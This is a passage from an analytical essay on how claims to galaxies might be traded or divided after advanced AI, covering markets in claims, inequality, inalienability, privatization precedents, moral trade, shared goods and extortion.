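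The argument that trade will move the surplus to people with linear preferences has a gap. It works only if the majority hardly cares about distant galaxies but still wants something else. In the proposed trade, the minority gives up its share of the Milky Way in exchange for distant galaxies. If the majority could already live as well as it wanted on its own share of the Milky Way, the minority's share would be worth nothing to it.

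People who are rich by today's standards might still want things such as land near home, because nobody can make more of a particular lakeshore. But buyers of shares can offer such land only if they own it, and competition for the best places could make it very expensive.

People may also sell to get things sooner. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander explains that the AI 2040 scenario pays every person a dividend that rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices. An offer of $25,000 for a claim would equal a full year's dividend in 2033, but only 1.6 per cent of one in 2035. If wealth grew that fast, buyers would have only a short time in which they could persuade most people to sell for an ordinary sum.

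People might also sell to gain status. A person who sells her claim can move ahead of neighbours who keep theirs, so each has a reason to sell. But if they all sell at the same price, their standing changes only relative to the buyers, and they have given up their galaxies without moving ahead of one another.

Finally, an owner with no use for more goods may care what a buyer does with the galaxy. A buyer could promise to leave a tenth of its stars untouched, or to allow no suffering there. Many buyers would give up little by making such a moral trade. The seller would need a way to enforce the promise, such as Forethought's nightwatchmen.

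Owners could also choose a use for their shares without selling them. *Splitting the Sun Equally* imagines giving each person a ten-billionth of the Sun's energy, which is roughly 2,000 times humanity's present power use and far more than one person could enjoy. It would let people assign their shares directly to large projects they like, such as terraforming planets or building continent-sized habitats, instead of making the projects buy the energy. Popular projects would then get energy even if their supporters had no money, whereas in a market a few rich enthusiasts could outbid them.

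### The market in AI 2040

The plan in the epilogue to AI 2040 and its supplement on space governance relies on people selling their claims to space. By its critics' account, the plan gives everyone claims worth on average about a ten-billionth of the reachable universe, or two galaxies by Ord's count. People may then trade these claims for assets on Earth, and rich people buy up other people's galaxies. The epilogue openly accepts that most people end up in a permanent underclass, though they are rich by the standards of 2026.

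Alexander, who helped write Plan A but is not listed as an author, says the team kept this material out of the main text because they worried that describing auctions that allocate galaxies would put off policymakers in Washington. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* replies that even a supplement can influence which policies people consider acceptable. It also stresses that the rich gain control only because the rules let people trade claims for earthly assets, and calls tradability "a design choice, not a law of nature".

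The plan tries to correct the result by reserving a tenth of resources for people who have behaved altruistically. If altruists would otherwise get 1 per cent of the surplus, the reserved tenth would raise their share to 10.9 per cent. If half of that tenth went to people who had only pretended to be altruistic, the altruists' share would be 5.9 per cent.

People would be strongly tempted to fake altruism. Suppose one person in a thousand qualifies for the reserved tenth. Two billion galaxies divided among 8 million people is 250 each, while an equal share of the rest is 2.25. A reputation for altruism would be worth more than a hundred ordinary shares. According to the critical essay, the scheme would probably be easy to game, and people who fear permanent inequality would respond by accumulating wealth, since a prize for goodness is much less certain. The essay describes the reserved tenth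 as one of the least likely parts of the scenario.

Forethought mentions taxing colonies and letting people vote on how to spend the proceeds as another way to set resources aside for impartial moral purposes. This avoids having to judge who was sincere. But it would fund only causes that a majority supports, and many altruists want things that most people find strange.

### What a galaxy might cost

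Critics also doubt that buyers would have enough money. Giving everyone a claim would put an enormous amount of property on the market at once, and many owners would care at least slightly about what happened in their part of the universe. All the wealth on Earth might not be enough to persuade more than a small minority to sell.

One rough estimate from early 2026 puts the price of a galaxy between $250 and $25,000 in money invested today. It assumes that the world's assets are worth about $500 trillion and that 20 billion galaxies are within reach. If bidders spent everything the world owns, each galaxy would sell for $25,000. The lower limit is based on a guess that if all the galaxies together sold for less than 1 per cent of the world's assets, whoever held power a thousand years later would probably declare the auction unfair and reverse the sales, or shoot down the buyers' probes.

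A related guess is that a millionth of the reachable universe, or 20,000 galaxies at $1,000 each, would cost about $20 million invested now. This implies a total of 20 billion galaxies. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* puts the total at only about 4 billion, which would make each galaxy five times as expensive but leave the price of a millionth unchanged.

At $1,000 each, all 20 billion galaxies would cost $20 trillion, and each of 8 billion people would receive $2,500 for an equal share. By the higher of the two recent estimates, the world's billionaires own almost exactly that much, so they would have to spend their entire fortunes to buy them all. If everyone instead held out for $1 million per share, the total would be $8 quadrillion, or sixteen times the value of all the assets in the world.

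So the critics are right that a minority could not buy out a majority that put a high value on its claims. But the price would depend on what sellers would accept, and a person who never thinks about space might gladly take $2,500. Buyers could also start with the people who needed cash most. A minority could therefore acquire a large share of the galaxies without buying any from owners who wanted to keep theirs.

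The $20 million figure depends on money keeping its share of the world's wealth until the auction, and there are several reasons to doubt this:

- Fortunes need constant management, and over long periods they tend to pass to the managers, or to revolutionaries.
- Companies issue new shares, which dilute the old ones.
- If machines could make almost anything from raw matter, the factories and shares people own today might lose their bargaining power. Against this, whoever controlled the most matter and energy would probably have the most military power too, and might keep it.
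- *dos capital* adds that people would have to remain the main owners of capital, and that governments would have to refrain from much redistribution.

An investment that lost 1 per cent of its relative value each year would keep 37 per cent of its original share after a century. Both this figure and the idea of a market in galaxies assume that property survives the arrival of superintelligent AI, which *On Owning Galaxies* doubts.

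Galaxies would sell for different prices. A probe can still reach the outermost ones, but nothing could ever return, so people who want to exchange discoveries with the rest of civilization would pay less for them. An altruist who only wants happy people to exist might bid the most for the most isolated galaxies. But even an altruist who trusts these numbers may have no reason to start saving, because some donations today may do a hundred times as much good by her standards.

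### Old wealth and permanent power

If everyone gets an equal share and can sell it, the system still favors people who are rich when trading begins. At $1,000 a galaxy, an extra million dollars now would later buy a thousand galaxies. The critical essay warns that people who believe this will try to get as rich as they can before advanced AI arrives. They may take reckless bets, cut corners and oppose safety measures that might delay their gains. The supplement similarly points out that people who expect bargaining power to decide the division will compete for position instead of cooperating to reduce risk.

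Some people see nothing wrong with a few heirs owning the galaxies, as long as everyone else can live in peace on about $10 million a year. The critical essay responds that poor people in rich countries no longer die of famine or plague, but still die because they are poor, for example when an illness goes untreated. It predicts that great wealth will remove today's causes of death but expose others that only the very rich can avoid. It also warns that politicians may repeat the claim that a permanent underclass is acceptable and drop the condition that everyone in it must be rich.

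The stronger of these points is that poverty affects survival, but this depends on how small the smallest share is. One star could keep a person alive for an extremely long time, so nobody who owned a galaxy would need to fear this kind of poverty soon.

Inequality on this scale might not be permanent either. In the first example, 99 per cent of the voters sold the galaxies for almost nothing. A commenter on the critical essay expects much more support for redistribution once AI does all the work, because people could no longer hope to become rich through effort. In an earlier post, *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Alexander considered whether benevolent superintelligences might remove old inequalities at once, or after letting the wealthy enjoy their status for a generation or two.

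Buyers who foresaw this would have a reason to pay more than the sellers demanded. If ten people bought 990 galaxies for 9 units of nearby goods, they would have to worry about the other 990 people as long as those people could still reach the probes or change the rules. A higher price might make the deal seem fair enough to last. But the buyers in that example have only one more unit to offer, so they could not buy much goodwill.

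### Forbidding or delaying sales

The critical essay would prevent all this by making shares inalienable, meaning owners could not transfer them. Owners could not sell a share, use it as security for a loan, or lease it for a thousand years. The law already contains similar limits. People cannot sell their organs in most countries, and in the United States they cannot sign away Social Security benefits or most pension rights. The usual objection is that such rules block trades that benefit both sides. The essay replies that nobody may sell herself into slavery either, even willingly.

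In the example, under a ban on sales, each of the 990 would lose less than 1 per cent of her nearby goods, while each of the ten would lose the chance to own 99 more galaxies. Whether this is a good result depends on what the ten would do with the galaxies. Because the ban applies to every buyer, it would prevent altruists from achieving most of what they could have, but it would also limit someone who wants to fill galaxies with suffering to a single galaxy.

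Most of the galaxies might then go unused. The essay argues that this is unlikely, because an owner could always mine her share and send the output home. That works for nearby stars, but nothing sent back from most of the reachable galaxies could ever arrive. The owners of those galaxies would have a reason to use them only if they wanted something to happen there that they would never see, and most of the 990 have no such wants.

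The comparison with slavery also fits selling the energy that keeps you alive better than selling a galaxy you will never visit, which is more like selling a painting. A narrower rule could give each person one star that they may not sell and let people trade the rest. A star each would take only a small part of the Milky Way. The rule would protect people's lives, though it would not satisfy someone who objects to extreme inequality in itself.

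A ban on transferring shares would be difficult to enforce because people can give up control while keeping ownership. Someone who may not sell her galaxy could accept money to let another person's AI run it. If the law also banned payment, she could agree to this for free and receive a large gift the following year. Rules that let people assign their shares to a cause would make such deals even harder to detect, since a bought assignment would look the same as a sincere one.

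The supplement raises a milder measure, a waiting period before anyone may sell, but describes it as somewhat paternalistic. The wait would give people time to discover what they want, learn what others would pay and become rich enough not to need quick cash. Galaxies move out of reach so slowly that even a thousand-year wait would waste almost nothing.

The law would also have to cover promises to sell, because people could otherwise agree today to sell on the first permitted date. A needy person might accept very little for such a promise, and the wait would then protect only people who didn't need the money. If people ran out of things to want during the thousand-year wait, buyers would have nothing to offer them at the end, so the wait would have nearly the same effect as a ban.

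### Vouchers and land lotteries

The critical essay compares the plan in AI 2040 to Russia's privatization of state companies. Late in 1992 the government began giving every citizen a voucher, with a face value of 10,000 roubles, to exchange for shares. People could also sell the vouchers, and many sold them cheaply or handed them to investment funds that later collapsed. Prices had risen more than twentyfold that year and destroyed people's savings, so they were poorly placed to wait for a better offer. Within a decade a small number of businessmen controlled much of Russian industry.

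The free sale of vouchers was only part of the cause. Managers and workers could buy up to 51 per cent of their own companies on favourable terms, so outsiders could often use their vouchers to buy only a minority of the shares. From 1995 the government also gave well-connected banks stakes in some of the largest oil and metal companies in return for loans. Those companies might have ended up with much the same owners even if selling vouchers had been banned.

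The Czech experience is a warning that control can pass to a few people even when no one is allowed to sell their share. Adults paid about 1,000 crowns for a booklet of points, which they used to bid for shares in state companies. They could not sell the points, but they could assign them to investment funds. One group, Harvard Capital and Consulting, which had no connection with the university, promised people ten times their money after a year. Funds collected about 70 per cent of the points in the first round, and some fund managers later moved the companies' assets into their own businesses.

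In Georgia, the original division of land lasted much longer. In the early 19th century, the state took land from the Creek and the Cherokee and gave it away by lottery. Surveyors cut some districts into much larger lots than others, and the economists Hoyt Bleakley and Joseph Ferrie compared farms on either side of the boundaries between them. For at least fifty years, farm sizes matched the original lots almost exactly, although owners were free to buy and sell. The difference in farm size across the boundaries took about 150 years to disappear.

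Bleakley and Ferrie also followed the families of men who entered the 1832 lottery, in which a typical prize was worth about as much as the median man owned. Winners could sell their land immediately. Their sons grew up to be no richer or more literate than the sons of men who won nothing. The children of a family that sold its galaxy might likewise be no richer for the sale, while the buyer's heirs would still own the galaxy.

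Trade moved quickly in Russia and slowly in Georgia partly because the property was different. Russian vouchers were interchangeable, and a buyer could collect thousands without travelling. A Georgian farmer who wanted more land usually needed a particular neighbour to sell land that held the neighbour's own house and fields. Claims to galaxies that nobody has reached would resemble the vouchers, so a minority could probably buy them up within a few years. Once people lived in those galaxies, undoing the purchases would be more like combining farms in Georgia, and a reply to each offer would take millions of years.

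## What happens when several groups want everything?

People with little use for their galaxies would sell them, leaving most galaxies with people who have linear preferences and might still want one another's. In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, William MacAskill argues that trade between these remaining groups is much less likely to benefit both sides than the earlier sales were.

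### Why there is little to trade

In an essay for Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine Annie and Bob, who worship different gods. Each owns ten billion galaxies and wants as many temples to their own god as possible. Bob will give up a galaxy only for something he values at least as much, but Annie can offer only another galaxy, so a swap would leave neither better off.

Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Her values are further from Annie's than Bob's are, but Annie can probably make a better deal with Claudia than with Bob. Annie could build her temples among living forests, and Claudia could let pilgrims into her nature reserves. Annie and Bob can't combine their goals this way, because nobody can worship both gods at once.

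In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) defines moral trade as trade "made possible by differences in the parties' moral views". In his main example, Victoria worries about farm animals and Paul about global poverty. She agrees to give 1 per cent of her income to fight poverty if he becomes a vegetarian. Each gives up something fairly minor for something they consider important, which Annie and Bob cannot do.

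People with opposite aims can still gain by not working against each other. In another of Ord's examples, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign against gun control and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for it. Both would rather have the $2,000 go to Oxfam, so they agree to send it there. Similarly, if Annie and Bob were each using a billion galaxies for weapons, both would gain by disarming. But once they had disarmed, they would again have nothing to trade.

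### Goods that serve two values

One thing can sometimes serve two values. People who think only pleasure matters and people who care mainly about wisdom might agree to create a society whose members are both very happy and very wise. Forethought calls this a hybrid good.

Suppose two linear groups each own half of the galaxies, and neither values what the other makes. Each gets 50 per cent of the value it would get from owning everything. If they fill every galaxy with a hybrid that each considers 80 per cent as good as its own ideal, each gets 80 per cent. A hybrid only 40 per cent as good would leave both worse off. Even a perfect hybrid could only double the value each group started with.

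Smaller concessions can also help. Suppose one owner wants pleasure in her galaxy and another wants freedom in his. If each gives up 1 per cent of their own ideal, and this makes their galaxy 30 per cent as good as it could be by the other's standards, each ends up with 129 per cent of what they had before.

Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that linear groups would find many good hybrids, because the best use of a galaxy may be very specific. They think the vast majority of experiences give less than half as much value for the same resources as the best ones. Two equal groups would do better with a hybrid than by using their resources separately only if each group considered it more than half as good as its own ideal.

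If a hundred equal groups each start with 1 per cent of the resources, a hybrid that was 5 per cent as good as each group's ideal would make every group five times as well off as it would be using its share alone, but the hybrid would have to suit a hundred different views.

### Differences over place, time and risk

Linear groups can also gain from a swap if they value different galaxies. *Stratified Utopia* gives an example in which a group with ordinary values puts a value of 100 on all the resources near Earth and 1 on all the distant ones, while a group with more unusual values does the reverse. If each group owns half of everything, each gets a value of 50.5. If the ordinary group takes everything near Earth and the other group takes the rest, each gets 100.

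This resembles the bargain over the Milky Way, except that neither group is satiable. It would not help Annie and Bob, who both want the distant galaxies because nearly all the resources are there.

Differences in patience can produce similar gains. Suppose two groups share a star that will shine steadily for ten billion years. The patient group values every year equally, while the impatient group discounts the future by one part in a billion a year. If the impatient group takes all the light for the first three billion years and the patient group takes the rest, the impatient group gets about 95 per cent of what the whole star is worth to it, and the patient group gets 70 per cent. If they divided the light equally every year, each would get only 50 per cent.

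Different attitudes to risk are less useful here. A linear group cares only about its average result, so it could buy risky claims, such as claims to galaxies that aliens may already have settled, from a more cautious owner. Two linear groups would trade these claims only if they disagreed about the odds, and good advice from AI would probably reduce such disagreements.

Ord suggests a lottery for people who could achieve more together but disagree about which project to pursue. Two people could flip a coin and both work on the winner's project. Annie and Bob could flip a coin for all 20 billion galaxies, but on average they would gain only if one owner could build more than twice as many temples with all of them as with half.

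### Paying together for a shared good

Much larger gains are possible if people with different linear wants also share one, even if it is weak. For example, people may each value ending poverty too little to pay for it alone but would fund it together. Paul Christiano's *Moral public goods* (2020) named such goods, though Milton Friedman had described the problem in 1962.

Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor apply this idea to galaxies in Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026). They imagine a million people who each own one distant galaxy. Each owner can fill her galaxy with copies of herself, which nobody else values, or with happy civilizations, which everyone values. Each owner values a galaxy of happy civilizations a thousandth as much as a galaxy of her own copies.

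If everyone chooses copies, each person gets 1 unit of value. If everyone funds the civilizations, each person gets a million galaxies worth a thousandth of a unit apiece, or 1,000 units in total. By their own standards, they are all a thousand times better off funding the civilizations, even though their preferences are linear.

However, each owner is tempted to let the others pay:

| Her choice | Value to her if nobody else pays | Value to her if everyone else pays |
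|---|---|---|
| Fill her galaxy with copies | 1 | 1,000.999 |
| Fund the shared good | 0.001 | 1,000 |

Whatever the others do, she gets 0.999 more by keeping her galaxy. If everyone reasons this way, each person keeps their own galaxy and gets 1 unit instead of 1,000.

A contract could solve this by taking effect only if all million people sign. Nobody could then enjoy the shared good without paying, so signing would be in everyone's interest. But even if each person independently had only a one-in-a-million chance of refusing, the contract would fail about 63 per cent of the time.

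Requiring only 90 per cent of people to sign would make the contract less fragile, but would again tempt people to let others contribute. In a model by Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor, each person signs with the probability that leaves them indifferent between signing and refusing. With a thousand people who value the shared good at a hundredth of the private one, the contract succeeds about 33 per cent of the time. By the same method, it would succeed about 81 per cent of the time in the million-person example. The model also has an outcome in which nobody signs because nobody expects the others to.

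People who can alter their own minds might avoid paying in another way. If a woman expects someone to offer such a contract, she could first make herself stop caring about the shared good. The organizer would then have no reason to include her, and the others would fund what she used to want. If everyone did this, nobody would fund the good.

The three writers therefore prefer a government that can tax people to fund shared goods that voters approve. A tax stops people from choosing not to pay, but it takes money from those who do not value the good, and a majority might never vote for what a minority wants. Someone would also have to enforce the tax across enormous distances.

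They also discuss evidential cooperation in large worlds, the idea that a person's choice is evidence about what similar minds elsewhere in a vast universe will choose. If she funds the shared good, she can expect many of them to fund it too, so she has less reason to leave the funding to others. This could persuade even a single ruler of Earth to fund it. But it works only for people who accept this way of making decisions, and the writers disagree about how large the effect would be.

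### When fewer people share the want

The value each person gets from joint funding is the number of people who contribute multiplied by how much each values the shared good relative to her private one. If the million owners valued it at a hundred-thousandth instead of a thousandth, each would get 10 units. At a millionth, each would get 1 unit, the same as from keeping her galaxy. If only 10,000 of them valued it at a thousandth and funded it together, each would also get 10 units. If only 500 did, each would get half a unit and would do better to keep her galaxy.

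Funding for shared goods therefore depends on ownership being spread among many people. In the simple market for claims, ten people ended up with almost every galaxy. They would fund a shared good together only if each valued it more than a tenth as much as a private good. A market that concentrates ownership could eliminate the most promising kind of trade among the winners.

People may also prefer to fund something narrower. Forethought gives the example of a nationalist in a world of ten billion people, a billion of whom share his nationality and his nationalism. He values his nation's benefit a hundred times as much as a good that everyone shares. Ten times as many people could help pay for the universal good, but he still does ten times better by joining his fellow nationalists. Annie might likewise join everyone who worships her god instead of funding something that Bob also wants.

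People could also jointly fund something terrible. If enough people slightly wanted wrongdoers to suffer, they could pay together for punishment that none of them would have funded alone. Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor acknowledge this danger but expect joint funding to help on the whole, because most people's values do not directly oppose one another. I find this plausible for most goods, though a few very bad projects could outweigh many good ones.

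### Threats

Anyone who refuses an ordinary trade keeps what they had. A threat is different because the person making it commits to doing something the other party hates unless that party hands over resources. In an example from Moorhouse and MacAskill, a person who does not care about animals threatens to mistreat a great many of them unless someone who does care pays. Whether or not the victim pays, they are likely to think the world would have been better if the threatener had never existed.

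*Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that the payoffs in extortion resemble those in ordinary bargaining, since both sides may prefer a payment to having the threat carried out. But a victim who pays may encourage others to try extortion. Ord notes a milder version of the problem in moral trade, where someone might start eating meat hoping that a vegetarian will pay him to stop.

Altruists may be especially vulnerable to extortion because they care about what happens to strangers everywhere. A man who only wants copies of himself would not give up resources to protect someone else's animals. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that people with the right moral views may be less willing to make threats. They could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody ever carried out a threat.

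Even a few threats could do enormous damage if people carry them out. Suppose people use 99 per cent of all resources as well as possible and 1 per cent to carry out the worst threats they can. If good and bad outcomes count equally, the result is 98 per cent as good as the best possible future. If bad outcomes count ten times as much, it is 89 per cent as good. If they count a hundred times as much, the harm outweighs all the good, and an empty universe would have been better. The same calculation applies if suffering takes fewer resources to create than happiness.

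*Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* recommends coalitions that punish anyone who attempts extortion. Criminal law already punishes extortion, and Moorhouse and MacAskill think it works reasonably well partly because most people dislike risk. It might work less well against a linear group, which would accept a large risk of losing its galaxies for a good enough chance of gaining more. They also note that laws against blackmail and duress do not prohibit every threat that could destroy value, and that it may be hard to write laws that do.

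### What an even split leaves

Suppose *k* linear groups find no useful trades and divide the galaxies equally. If no group sees any value in what the others do, each gets 1/*k* of the value it would get from owning everything. With 20 billion galaxies, ten groups would get 2 billion each, but each would consider the result only 10 per cent as good as having them all.

People with logarithmic preferences would be much happier with this split. If their utility were the logarithm of the number of galaxies they owned, 2 billion galaxies would be worth about 90 per cent as much to them as 20 billion. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* argues that much greater resources could reduce the reasons for conflict, but its argument relies on diminishing returns, which linear groups do not have.

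Linear groups might therefore prefer to fight. Suppose each of ten groups thinks it has a 15 per cent chance of winning everything in a war that would destroy a fifth of the galaxies. Each would expect to get 12 per cent of the original galaxies by fighting, compared with 10 per cent from an even split. Their estimates add up to 150 per cent, so they cannot all be right, but the groups might not discover this until the war had started.

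How good the split is also depends on what each group thinks of its neighbours' galaxies:

| Equal groups | Others' galaxies are worthless to it | Others' galaxies are a tenth as good as its own | Others' galaxies are a tenth as bad as its own are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 55% | 45% |
| 5 | 20% | 28% | 12% |
| 10 | 10% | 19% | 1% |
| 100 | 1% | 10.9% | −8.9% |

As the number of groups grows, a group's view of an even split depends more on what it thinks of the other groups' shares than on its own. A commenter on *Stratified Utopia* points out that some people's ideal worlds would be bad by others' standards. For example, one person might see wild nature as endless suffering, while another might think life in an environment run entirely by AI would be torture. In the last row of the table, a group that even mildly dislikes what the others do prefers an empty universe to the even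 split.
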